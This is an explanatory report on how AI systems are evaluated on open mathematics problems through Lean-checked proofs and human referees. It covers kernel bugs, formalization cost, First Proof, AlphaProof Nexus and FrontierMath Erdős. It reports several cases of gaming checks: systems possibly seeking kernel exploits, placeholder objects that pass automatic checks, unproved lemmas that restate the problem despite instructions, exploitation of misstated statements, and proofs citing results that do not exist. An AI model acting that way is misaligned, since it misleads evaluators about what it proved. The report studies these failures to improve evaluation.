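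The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which is about the Collatz episode, points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean.

A second checker is still the best protection. Comparator can run nanoda alongside Lean's own kernel, so a false proof has to get past both. The second checker needs to be independent. The checker presented in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) can verify all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official one. But the part that handles the definitions involved in the Collatz bug was adapted from the official kernel, and it had the same bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of these checkers, tests them on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them mainly by how many invalid proofs they accept.

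### Have these bugs produced false results?

None of these kernel bugs is known to have undermined an established theorem. Exploiting the three bugs fixed in September required deliberately constructed input. The Collatz bug could be reached only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary processing would have caught the error. A mathematician writing a normal proof would be very unlikely to trigger any of these bugs by accident.

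An AI system under test, however, may search for such input. In the first run of FrontierMath Erdős, five systems made 340 attempts and Comparator accepted three submissions, all from GPT-6 Astra. One exceeded the budget, so only two counted towards the score, and a false acceptance of either would have accounted for half of it. The results appeared on September 1, two weeks before the release that fixed Selsam's three bugs, so the kernel that checked the submissions probably still contained those bugs.

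The best reason to believe these proofs is that Bloom read them and could explain their arguments in ordinary mathematical language. A proof that exploited a kernel bug would have no such argument, because at some point it would have to use a strange object unrelated to the problem.

The Collatz episode supports Epoch AI's view that false acceptances will be fairly easy to recognize, since a short demonstration of the bug came only three days after the sensational claim. Recognizing an exploit could take much longer if it were a small step in an otherwise genuine proof of a hundred thousand lines.

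It is harder to predict whether false acceptances will also be as rare as Epoch AI expects. The models that are best at solving open problems are probably also among the best at finding bugs in the kernel, and models already helped people find such bugs in 2026. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using an up-to-date second checker and by keeping every accepted proof to recheck whenever the developers fix a bug. These precautions take very little effort compared with finding the proof.

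### What acceptance does not establish

Comparator checks proofs against the trusted statement exactly as written, including any mistakes in it. If the evaluator forgot the symbol ℚ, Comparator would accept the four-line proof of the misstated Erdős–Straus conjecture and reject a proof of the actual conjecture because its statement didn't match.

Some tasks need human judgment even when the trusted statement is right. Comparator lets an evaluator leave a definition blank for the system to fill in, for example to say whether a conjecture is true or false. The system can then use the loophole described earlier and answer the question by restating it. According to Lean's documentation, someone or something else must therefore always check such answers.

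Comparator also cannot determine where a proof came from. It would accept a correct Lean version of the solution to problem #397, the old olympiad selection question, just as it would accept the first proof of a famous conjecture. Mathematicians have to read an accepted proof to find out whether it contains a new idea, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that the proofs from their test have not yet been properly digested.

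## What a formal proof costs, and human referees as the alternative

A mathematician writing a paper can cite a published theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can use a theorem only if somebody has already proved it in Lean. If Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks the theorem, the system has to prove it first, along with any other missing results that the theorem's proof depends on. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this may cost more than the new argument. A system with a correct solution can therefore run out of money before it finishes the formal proof, and score zero.

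### The unit distance proof

The extreme case is the OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which is 18 pages long in prose. According to Epoch AI, a later effort to formalize it took 1.2 million lines of Lean, or about 67,000 lines for each page of prose, mainly because the argument relies on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library.

The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026), which presents an AI system for formalizing research papers, suggests that most of that length came from missing results. It has 14,831 lines, about one-eightieth as many, because it assumes two theorems from the earlier literature instead of proving them. Another AI system, Aleph Prover, assumed the same two theorems and needed roughly 33,000 lines, so length also depends on how concisely a system writes, but that difference is small next to a factor of 80.

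FrontierMath Erdős gives a system a budget of $300 per problem. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.5's output at $30 per million tokens (word fragments), so writing out 1.2 million lines once would cost $360, even at only ten tokens a line. A system that knew the disproof from the start would still have failed, unless it found a much shorter proof of the missing result.

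### What more ordinary proofs cost

Most proofs take far less work to formalize. LeanMarathon is a team of AI agents, all running GPT-5.5, that turns a research paper into Lean. One agent splits the paper's argument into small lemmas and states each one in Lean, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Another compares the main theorems in Lean with those in the paper. Further agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, starting with those that don't depend on anything unproved. When a lemma is false or misstated, a repair agent goes back to the paper and changes the plan.

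Zhang and colleagues tried this on two recent papers about Erdős problems.

| Material | Main theorems | Lines of Lean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a problem of Erdős and Graham about irrational sums (#1051) | 4 | 8,513 | $257 |
| Problem #1196, from a paper on sets in which no number divides another | 1 | 3,988 | $189 |
| Problems #164 and #1217, from the same paper | 2 | About 10,600 more, added to the file for #1196 | $624 |

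This is 2,100 to 5,300 lines per theorem. The unit distance formalization is about 300 times as long as the one for #1196.

The first two runs would fit within a $300 budget, but that money covered only formalization, because LeanMarathon started with the complete prose proof. A system in FrontierMath Erdős must also find the proof within the $300. Newer models may do the work more cheaply.

Much of the formal proofs' length comes from steps that the papers barely mention. The proof for #1217 is about 62 lines of prose and became roughly 84 separate statements in Lean. One step that the paper calls a routine calculation needed about 14 lemmas. In #1196, one sentence relies on the Dirichlet eta function being increasing. Mathlib had no proof of this, so the agents had to construct one using probability theory.

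LeanMarathon also attempted the unit distance disproof and failed. Mathlib had almost none of the number theory involved, and the system's rules did not allow it to assume results as axioms. It filled the gap with dummy objects that passed the automatic checks but had none of the properties the later steps needed. Harmonic's Aristotle couldn't finish even the two ordinary papers. After 40 hours on the first, it had produced 751 lines, with a `sorry` at each of the two hardest points.

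A Lean-based test therefore favours problems with elementary solutions. Bloom and Mehta formalized their theorem about unit fractions on the same timescale as the writing of the paper, which they attributed to the mathematics being relatively elementary and self-contained. If a system has a choice between a long elementary argument and a short one that cites deep theorems, it may be able to formalize only the long one.

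### How well systems formalize known results

*Formal Conjectures* also reports how many of its 100 audited statements AI systems could prove. None of these statements is an open problem. A model without tools has to write a complete Lean proof in one go. With tools, it can run Lean, read the error messages and try again.

| Model | Without Lean tools | With Lean tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 66% (inside AlphaProof Nexus) |
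| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that runs Gemini in a loop with Lean and passes smaller steps to AlphaProof, costs up to $100 per problem. The figures without tools are averages over ten runs, but each figure with tools comes from a single run, so the gap between 66% and 68% means little. The gain from using Lean is much too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet 5 more than doubled its score without any change to the model.

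Only 50 of the 100 statements are research results. Another 34 are simple checks that a definition works as intended, nine are basic facts about new definitions, and seven come from textbooks. The 22% that Gemini proved could therefore all be easy statements. Claude Opus 5 proved 68, so at least 18 of those must be research results, since only 50 statements are not. Its success rate on research results is at least 36%, and could be much higher.

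These scores still do not isolate skill at formalization. The researchers did not necessarily give the systems the known prose proofs, so a model may have had to remember or rediscover an argument before formalizing it. Google DeepMind has since released a second set of 100 problems, all of them solved research problems that had no formal proof at the time. Many such problems are available, because only 42% of the 2,923 solved research problems in the whole collection have a known formal proof.

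### The score as a product

To solve a problem in a Lean-based test, a system has to find a correct argument and then formalize it before the money runs out. The expected score is therefore a product:

score = (chance of finding a correct argument) × (chance of formalizing it within the budget, once found).

Suppose a system finds correct arguments for 10% of the problems and formalizes 30% of those arguments, so it scores 3%. The table compares two ways of doubling that score.

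| System | Finds an argument | Formalizes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Better at formalization only | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Better at mathematics only | 20% | 30% | 6% |

Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two improved systems apart, although one of them has no new mathematical ability. A larger Mathlib could raise scores just as a better system would, because systems would have less to rebuild.

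A score of zero is even harder to interpret. A system that found correct arguments for seven of the 68 conjectures, and had a 10% chance of formalizing each one, would score zero almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. But if the formal statements are right and the checker works, a system's score can't exceed the number of correct arguments it found.

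The formula's two factors are hard to measure separately. The second is an average over the arguments that the system finds. If those arguments tend to use deep theorems from distant fields, as the unit distance disproof did, the factor will be lower than a test on ordinary theorems suggests. Finding a proof and formalizing it also draw on the same budget. A system that spends $200 of its $300 on finding a proof has $100 left to formalize it, and formalizing #1196 alone cost $189.

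Formalization can also help a system find a correct argument. While working on the Erdős–Graham paper, LeanMarathon's agents found a genuine gap in the published proof and repaired it. A system that writes in Lean as it goes can catch such a mistake before building further on it.

### Separating the two factors

An evaluator can measure formalization separately by giving the system correct prose proofs of comparable theorems, with the same budget as in the main test. If the system formalizes 30% of them and scores 3% on the open problems, it probably finds arguments for about 10%. Comparable theorems are hard to choose, however, because nobody knows what a solution to an open problem will look like. A formalization rate measured on proofs like the one for #1196 would be far too high for a problem that needs the methods of the unit distance disproof.

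Another option is to let the system assume theorems that are missing from the library. *Beyond the Library* shows how much this can save, but it used a finished proof to identify the two theorems to assume. For an open problem, the system would have to request theorems as it needed them, and someone would have to check each one against the literature. A single false assumption could make everything provable, and even a faithful copy of a published theorem carries some risk, given the gaps Browning and colleagues found in journal papers. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this danger by banning added axioms.

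The most direct solution is to score the prose argument as well. The system would submit it before starting the Lean version, and each stage would have its own budget, so a long search could not use up the money for formalization. But then someone has to decide whether the prose is correct, and the best evidence on what that involves comes from the First Proof project.

### First Proof

First Proof, which uses solved but unpublished research problems, accepts proofs in ordinary prose. For the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten questions from their own work, along with encrypted answers, and gave anyone a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) warns readers not to treat this list as a benchmark yet.

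About five of the OpenAI model's proofs and about six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that, across all entries, AI had solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least partially. The best public models had solved only two in the organizers' earlier tests.

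It was hard to know what these numbers measured. OpenAI said that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Grading was just as uncertain because it was done through informal online discussion. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, because models overstated the known results they cited or made a crucial mistake deep in a long calculation. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had produced thousands of pages of garbage along with the correct solutions.

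The organizers ran the second round themselves. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten new problems from fields as varied as computability theory and stochastic differential equations. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before choosing the problems, they let several leading models try each candidate for up to 30 minutes, and none solved any of the final ten.

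They then tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around public models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without human help. A technical fault prevented one system from returning a proof for one problem, which left 39 submissions.

Thirty specialists graded the submissions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Each submission went to two or three referees under an animal name instead of the system's name. The grades followed journal practice: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

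For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. For two others, the best submission needed major revisions. On the last, a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The count of seven combines the results of all four systems, though the best system came close to it alone. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best model with six or seven basically correct answers.

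A third round followed in the autumn. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, one of the academic systems from the second round, got nine answers right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Three other systems got four, three and none. The problems and systems changed each time, so the rise from about six to nine is only a rough sign of progress.

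GPT-6 Astra did much better on First Proof than on FrontierMath Erdős, where a pre-release version solved two of 68 conjectures. Part of the gap must come from the problems, since experts had already solved every First Proof problem with a short proof. Some of it may also come from First Proof not requiring Lean, but we can't tell how much from these two results, because the problems differ too.

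### Referees compared with Lean

Human referees can grade almost any kind of mathematics, whether or not Mathlib covers it. First Proof's second round, for example, included problems about von Neumann algebras and tropical geometry. A Lean-based test would have to leave out many current research topics because Mathlib still lacks the definitions for them.

Referees can also give much more than a pass-or-fail verdict. They were impressed that one system had solved the problem on stochastic differential equations by a new route. On another problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published, and several submissions copied his wording without citing him. Lean would have accepted all of these proofs, if correct, and its output would not have shown these differences. A grade of "major revisions" can also show that a system is getting close, whereas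 a Lean-based test would only give it a zero.

Human refereeing requires expert labour, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that all of it has to be repeated for every new system. With two or three referees each, 39 submissions required between 78 and 117 reports. Their own first run consisted of 340 attempts, which Comparator checked without any referee reports. Two referees per attempt would have had to write 680.

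Referees would also find open problems less rewarding, because most of the solutions they read would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that in Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems, only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were meaningfully correct. A scoring rule can discourage weak submissions. In First Proof's third round, scores ran from −1 to 1 and a missing answer counted as 0, so a bad proof could score lower than no answer. One system declined to answer five of the ten problems.

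Referees also disagree. Some second-round referees asked the organizers where the boundaries between the four grades lay. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the 39 submissions to build a test for AI graders, but kept only those on which the referees agreed. AI graders could eventually do much of the reading, but an evaluator would then rely on one language model to judge whether another had made a subtle mistake.

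Abouzaid and colleagues report a pattern that makes such mistakes easy to miss. The AI systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes with a vague appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A careful specialist can catch this, especially when a correct proof already exists. Open problems have no such proof, and fewer people can judge an argument as it gets more advanced, but Lean rejects a skipped step however advanced the mathematics is.

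The two methods can be combined. Lean can be used to determine which conjectures count as solved, while referees read the best prose argument from each failed attempt to find out how often a system had the right idea but could not formalize it. For GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures on FrontierMath Erdős, that would take at least 132 reports, more than the whole second round of First Proof. A random sample of 20 failures would need only 40 reports and would give a rough estimate.

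## Controlled runs on formal open problems

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI ran AI systems on whole lists of formal open problems and reported the failures along with the successes. The systems worked without human help. The best solve rates ranged from 44% on a sample of little-known conjectures about integer sequences to 3% on the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

### How AlphaProof Nexus searches for a proof

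AlphaProof Nexus is the most elaborate of these systems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues built it from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, and AlphaProof, which specializes in short Lean proofs (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026).

The search starts from a Lean file with a formal statement and a `sorry`. Gemini works through the problem in prose, then replaces the `sorry` with a plan made of smaller lemmas, most of which still end in `sorry`. Lean checks that the lemmas would together prove the theorem. AlphaProof then tries each lemma and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof shows that the plan depends on a false claim. Gemini revises the plan and tries again.

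Several copies of this process run at once and share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is complete, but it can't rank unfinished proofs by how close they are to completion. A cheaper Gemini model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system uses the results to compute Elo ratings, as in chess, which help determine which unfinished proofs it develops further.

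Problem #125, open since 1996, concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums have positive lower density, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof first proved every lemma except the one that contained nearly all the difficulty. Gemini split that lemma into three, which AlphaProof then proved. The first was that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be arbitrarily close to 1. The second was that the sums leave a gap wherever this happens, and the third was the conclusion that follows from the other two.

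A small case shows where the gap comes from. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest sum of distinct powers of 3 below 243 is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest sum of distinct powers of 4 below 256 is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. Adding one number of each kind gives a total of at most 121 + 85 = 206 if both are below these limits, and at least 243 otherwise, so no total falls from 207 to 242. The full proof uses such gaps repeatedly to show that the set of totals has lower density zero.

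Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best unfinished proofs from a sample of failures. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this had no effect. Other attempts relied on supposedly well-known theorems that turned out not to exist, each left as a `sorry` in the Lean file.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

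The easiest list contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini selected 500 from a pool of 2,649 open conjectures, following instructions to choose non-trivial, interesting ones and avoid famous problems. The researchers later excluded eight for technical reasons. Few people seem to have worked on most of the conjectures. Adamczewski found that one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them, and that the OEIS entries for 47% list no links or references.

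AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 conjectures (9%). In OEIS Open, Adamczewski gave the same conjectures to general language models with a much simpler set-up. The models could run commands, including Lean, edit files, and check their remaining budget. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. Each solved conjecture cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model.

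Adamczewski also drew a random sample of 100 conjectures and raised the budget to $200 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the sample, GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29%. Across his runs, the solve rate rose by roughly ten percentage points each time spending increased tenfold. If that trend continued, Claude Fable 5 would need about $2,000 per conjecture to solve 54%.

Extra tools made no noticeable difference to the scores, though a sample of 100 is too small to reveal a gain of a few points. Adamczewski gave three of the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and, in separate runs, a more complex agent that could delegate work to copies of itself, store notes and keep a to-do list. The library may have had little to offer on conjectures that hardly anyone had written about, a limitation that would not apply to a famous Erdős problem with decades of partial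 results.

Adamczewski favours simple tools, but the difference between 147 and 44 solved conjectures does not show that AlphaProof Nexus's elaborate search was wasted effort, because the models and the review of the conjectures also differed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. People had reviewed the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus solved and found them correctly formalized, but nobody had reviewed the 147.

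Tsoukalas and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding the model fixed. They took nine statements of Erdős problems that the full system had solved and gave them to a basic version, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro alternated between writing Lean and reading the error messages. The basic version solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the harder ones, but about half as much on most of the others. Because the test included only statements the full system had solved, it couldn't show whether the basic version would have solved others. Versions that used smaller models instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the nine.

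### Solves that cost a dollar

Some of the 147 solves are false. In August, Adamczewski announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) on a mailing list for people who work on the encyclopedia, who soon found errors. Two sequences were mixed up in one formal statement. Another conjecture was that a certain term exists for every positive whole number n, but the Lean version also included n = 0, and a model used that case to disprove the Lean version. Each of these results cost about a dollar or less.

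The paper's list of solved conjectures includes another example, which cost $3 to solve. Neil Sloane, the encyclopedia's founder, had conjectured that one of its sequences matches a sequence in another paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the formal statement was true by definition.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by making their system first prove that each definition gave the correct initial terms of its sequence. This check catches a wrong definition of the main sequence, but not a conjecture that covers the wrong range of n or compares a sequence with itself.

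Adamczewski advises scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, which covers more than a third of the results. His paper lists the 100 most expensive of the 153 solved conjectures, and the cheapest on that list cost $3, so the other 53 cost about $3 or less. Many of these may simply be easy. Until someone checks them, the 30% is best read as the share of formal statements that the model settled. The share of intended conjectures that it settled is lower by an unknown amount.

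Some of the expensive solutions involved substantial mathematics. One conjecture is that if you divide each of the squares 1², 2², ..., n² by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, below the limit of 12. The proof cost $86 and uses Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, which are standard but advanced tools of number theory.

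### Erdős statements of every difficulty

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures. The list contained whatever contributors had happened to formalize, so it mixed obscure questions, famous conjectures and easier variants of both. The system solved nine statements (2.5%), which belong to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed these results to determine the status of each problem.

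| Problem | What the system solved | Status of the problem in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| #125, #152, #846 | The main question of each | Solved |
| #26 | A variant, which it disproved | Solved, because the variant claimed less than the original |
| #741 | Both parts | Marked as solved, although one reading of "density" remains open |
| #12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| #138 | A variant | Open |

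AlphaProof Nexus proved a much easier variant of Problem #138 than the one in FrontierMath Erdős. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however you colour the numbers from 1 to N with two colours, k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the difference between W(k + 1) and W(k) grows without limit, which is also true of a sequence as slow as k². The version in FrontierMath Erdős is that the k-th root of W(k) grows without limit, which is false even for 2^k, because its k-th root is always 2. Erdős posed both questions, but proving the first does little to settle the second.

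Each of the nine solves cost a few hundred dollars. That figure excludes the 344 problems the system failed to solve, each of which it could work on for up to 3,000 rounds. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems the system could solve was itself a significant expense, but they give no total, so readers can't calculate the full cost per solve.

*Formal Conjectures* includes a frozen sample of 100 of its open statements, intended for repeated use. In the first runs, on modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them. Maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen have a formal proof, one follows from the solution of a related conjecture, and the other three had already been settled in the literature.

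Three systems scored zero on this list, but 14 new results have since followed, so the problems were not all out of reach. The 14 results don't give a solve rate for any one system, because they came from many people and AI systems with different budgets.

### The FrontierMath Erdős protocol

Adamczewski and Bloom limited FrontierMath Erdős to problems that Bloom considered difficult and important. Each system gets one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. It may spend up to $300 at the developer's standard prices and work for up to 72 hours, and it can keep revising its proof until it succeeds or reaches either limit.

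The system has Lean, Mathlib, Python and SageMath (a program for algebra and number theory), but no network access. It also has OEIS Open's more complex agent and its library of 476,000 papers. Neither had raised scores there, but Adamczewski and Bloom included both because future models may make better use of them.

Only a proof or disproof of the exact statement counts. If a system showed that one of the conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often regard that as a definitive result, since it explains why nobody can settle the problem, but the system would score zero. Some of the 68 conjectures may also be impossible to prove or disprove, and no system could solve those. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem about colouring the plane.

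### Two solves in 340 attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, a score of 3%, disproving #74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving #126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none.

Two of those four, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 44% and 43% of the integer sequence sample with $200 per conjecture. Both scored zero here with $300. Some of the drop may come from formalization, because integer sequences need fewer definitions and less background than many Erdős problems. Most of it is probably because few people had tried the sequence conjectures, while specialists had worked on these problems for decades without solving them.

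The cost per solve rose just as sharply. Sixty-eight attempts at $300 each cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 for each of the two solves. Claude Opus 4.8's average of $10 on the integer sequences excludes its failed attempts. Even if every failed attempt had used its full $50, the cost per solve would have been only about $130.

Epoch AI describes AI breakthroughs on problems of this calibre as "real but still fairly uncommon", which is fair for systems that must deliver the proof in Lean for $300.

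### The pricing error

GPT-6 Astra's score depends on a correction that Adamczewski and Bloom made after the run. Their software had calculated the model's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had cost $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token count, and counted a solve only if its recalculated cost was $300 or less. This removed one result, a disproof of #1 that had cost $405. They argue that the failures needed no correction because an attempt that failed with more than $500 would also have failed with $300.

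They acknowledge one weakness in that argument. The system could check its remaining budget, but the tool showed the wrong amount. When GPT-6 Astra had spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. If the tool had correctly shown that the money was running out, the system might have stopped exploring earlier and started writing up its best idea. On #1, GPT-6 Astra finished when the tool showed only a little over $200 spent, so the displayed budget gave it no reason to hurry. It is unknown whether it would have finished within a true $300.

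Keeping the run was reasonable, since the alternative was to discard it and pay for another. But the correction matters a good deal because the score is so small. With #1 included, GPT-6 Astra would have solved three conjectures instead of two.

### More attempts and more money

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave the same version of GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the agent. They keep these results separate from the score because the conditions varied and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Across all attempts, including the scored run, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures.

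| Problem | Conjecture, in brief | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | If every selection from n positive whole numbers has a different sum, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | A network can be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
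| #126 | The number of primes that divide sums of two members of a set of n numbers grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | The Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Every rational number from 1 up to, but not including, 2 is the growth rate of some forbidden-pattern problem in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have the required property, and the conjecture was that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least a constant fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

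The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The 14 successful attempts account for about $4,600 of this. Nearly all the rest was spent on failed attempts, which nobody could have avoided without knowing in advance which problems the system could solve.

The successes were concentrated on a few problems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at #74 and #126. A few more tries did not help with most of the list. The system completed between two and five attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, 172 in total, and solved none of them. For the other three conjectures it solved, #1, #548 and #571, every solve cost more than $300 and the system failed at least once on each problem, which suggests that money and luck matter near the limit of what it can do.

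GPT-6 Astra sometimes found different proofs when it solved a problem more than once. On a first reading, Bloom and Adamczewski counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of #74, and three among the four proofs of #126. The arguments for #126 led to theorems of different strength, the strongest of which shows that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the square root of n. This variety makes it less likely that the system was recalling a single unpublished solution from its training data. The two disproofs of #1 appear to be essentially the same.

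### How the disproof of #74 works

A network is two-colourable, or bipartite, if you can colour its points red and blue so that every link joins a red point to a blue one. You can do this unless the network contains a ring with an odd number of points. Around a ring of five, the colours run red, blue, red, blue, red, so the link from the last point back to the first joins two red points.

In 1982 Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi considered infinite networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that you can make any part with n points two-colourable by removing at most f(n) links, where f(n) grows without limit but very slowly. They suspected that, however slowly f grows, some network of this kind still needs infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if f grows slowly enough.

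The proof first reduces the problem to finite networks, because an infinite network is three-colourable whenever all its finite parts are. It then relies on the network having only a few separate short odd rings. For example, ten triangles that share no links cover at most 30 points, and making them two-colourable requires removing at least ten links, one from each. If f(30) is only 3, the network can't contain ten such triangles. Removing a few links therefore destroys all the short odd rings.

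The proof removes odd rings in stages, starting with the shortest. Since the network is finite, it eventually has no odd rings left and is two-colourable. The removed links are then put back in reverse order. A returning link may join two points of the same colour, as in the ring of five, where it joins two red points. Colouring one of them green solves that case. In a larger network, two green points might be linked to each other, so the proof restricts where green appears, which is possible because each stage returns only a few links.

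The Lean proof shows only that a suitable f exists. According to Bloom's summary, the argument seems to work when f(n) grows like log n / log log n. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 5 for a million points.

This argument requires no deep theorems that Mathlib lacks, and the cheapest of the six disproofs cost only $47. The proofs of #126 are also elementary and fairly short. Both solves that counted towards the score are therefore the kind that a Lean-based test favours. The proof of #571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of the five, cost more than twice the budget.

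### The record up to October 29

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 conjectures, including these five. The other 12 were still open when Epoch AI announced the test on September 1. The results page accompanying Adamczewski and Bloom sorts solutions by where they came from, and one conjecture can have solutions of several kinds.

| Origin of the solution | Conditions | Counts towards a model's score |
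|---|---|---|
| Scored run | One attempt, $300 and 72 hours | Yes |
| Epoch AI's other attempts | Larger budgets or a different agent | No |
| Outside Epoch AI | Any method, with or without AI | No |

Among the September results, #74 and #126 belong to the first group, and #1, #548 and #571 belong to the second. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs belongs to the third group, and those proofs solved many of the 68 conjectures at once.

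The 17 solved conjectures make up 25% of the list. That figure combines the work of everyone who tried, and nobody has added up the total cost. The best score in the September run was only 3%, but one system achieved it with a single attempt per problem, at a known price.

Epoch AI can still use all 17 when it compares models. The latest published training cutoff among the models it had evaluated by October 29 was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures.

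## Solutions announced outside controlled runs

The most famous AI results of 2026 came from AI companies and their employees, who chose which problems to attempt, how much to spend and what to announce, instead of working through a fixed list of problems on a fixed budget. The results include computer-checked proofs for two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

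### The main results from May to November

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by finding arrangements of points with more pairs exactly one unit apart than Erdős had thought possible. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof and published a simpler version in a companion paper, according to Quanta Magazine. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the model's proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it. The disproof stands, and people substantially improved the result within weeks.

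The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which does not settle the two-dimensional case. Adamczewski and Bloom note that he said he found it using Claude Fable 5. One can check such an example using only algebra, by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Liu cites an explanation of the counterexample that Terence Tao published on July 21.

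OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed on September 8, and in October the company published 722 manuscripts at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned that the others could contain errors. The company withdrew some of the preprints within two days, according to a Retraction Watch report that Liu cites.

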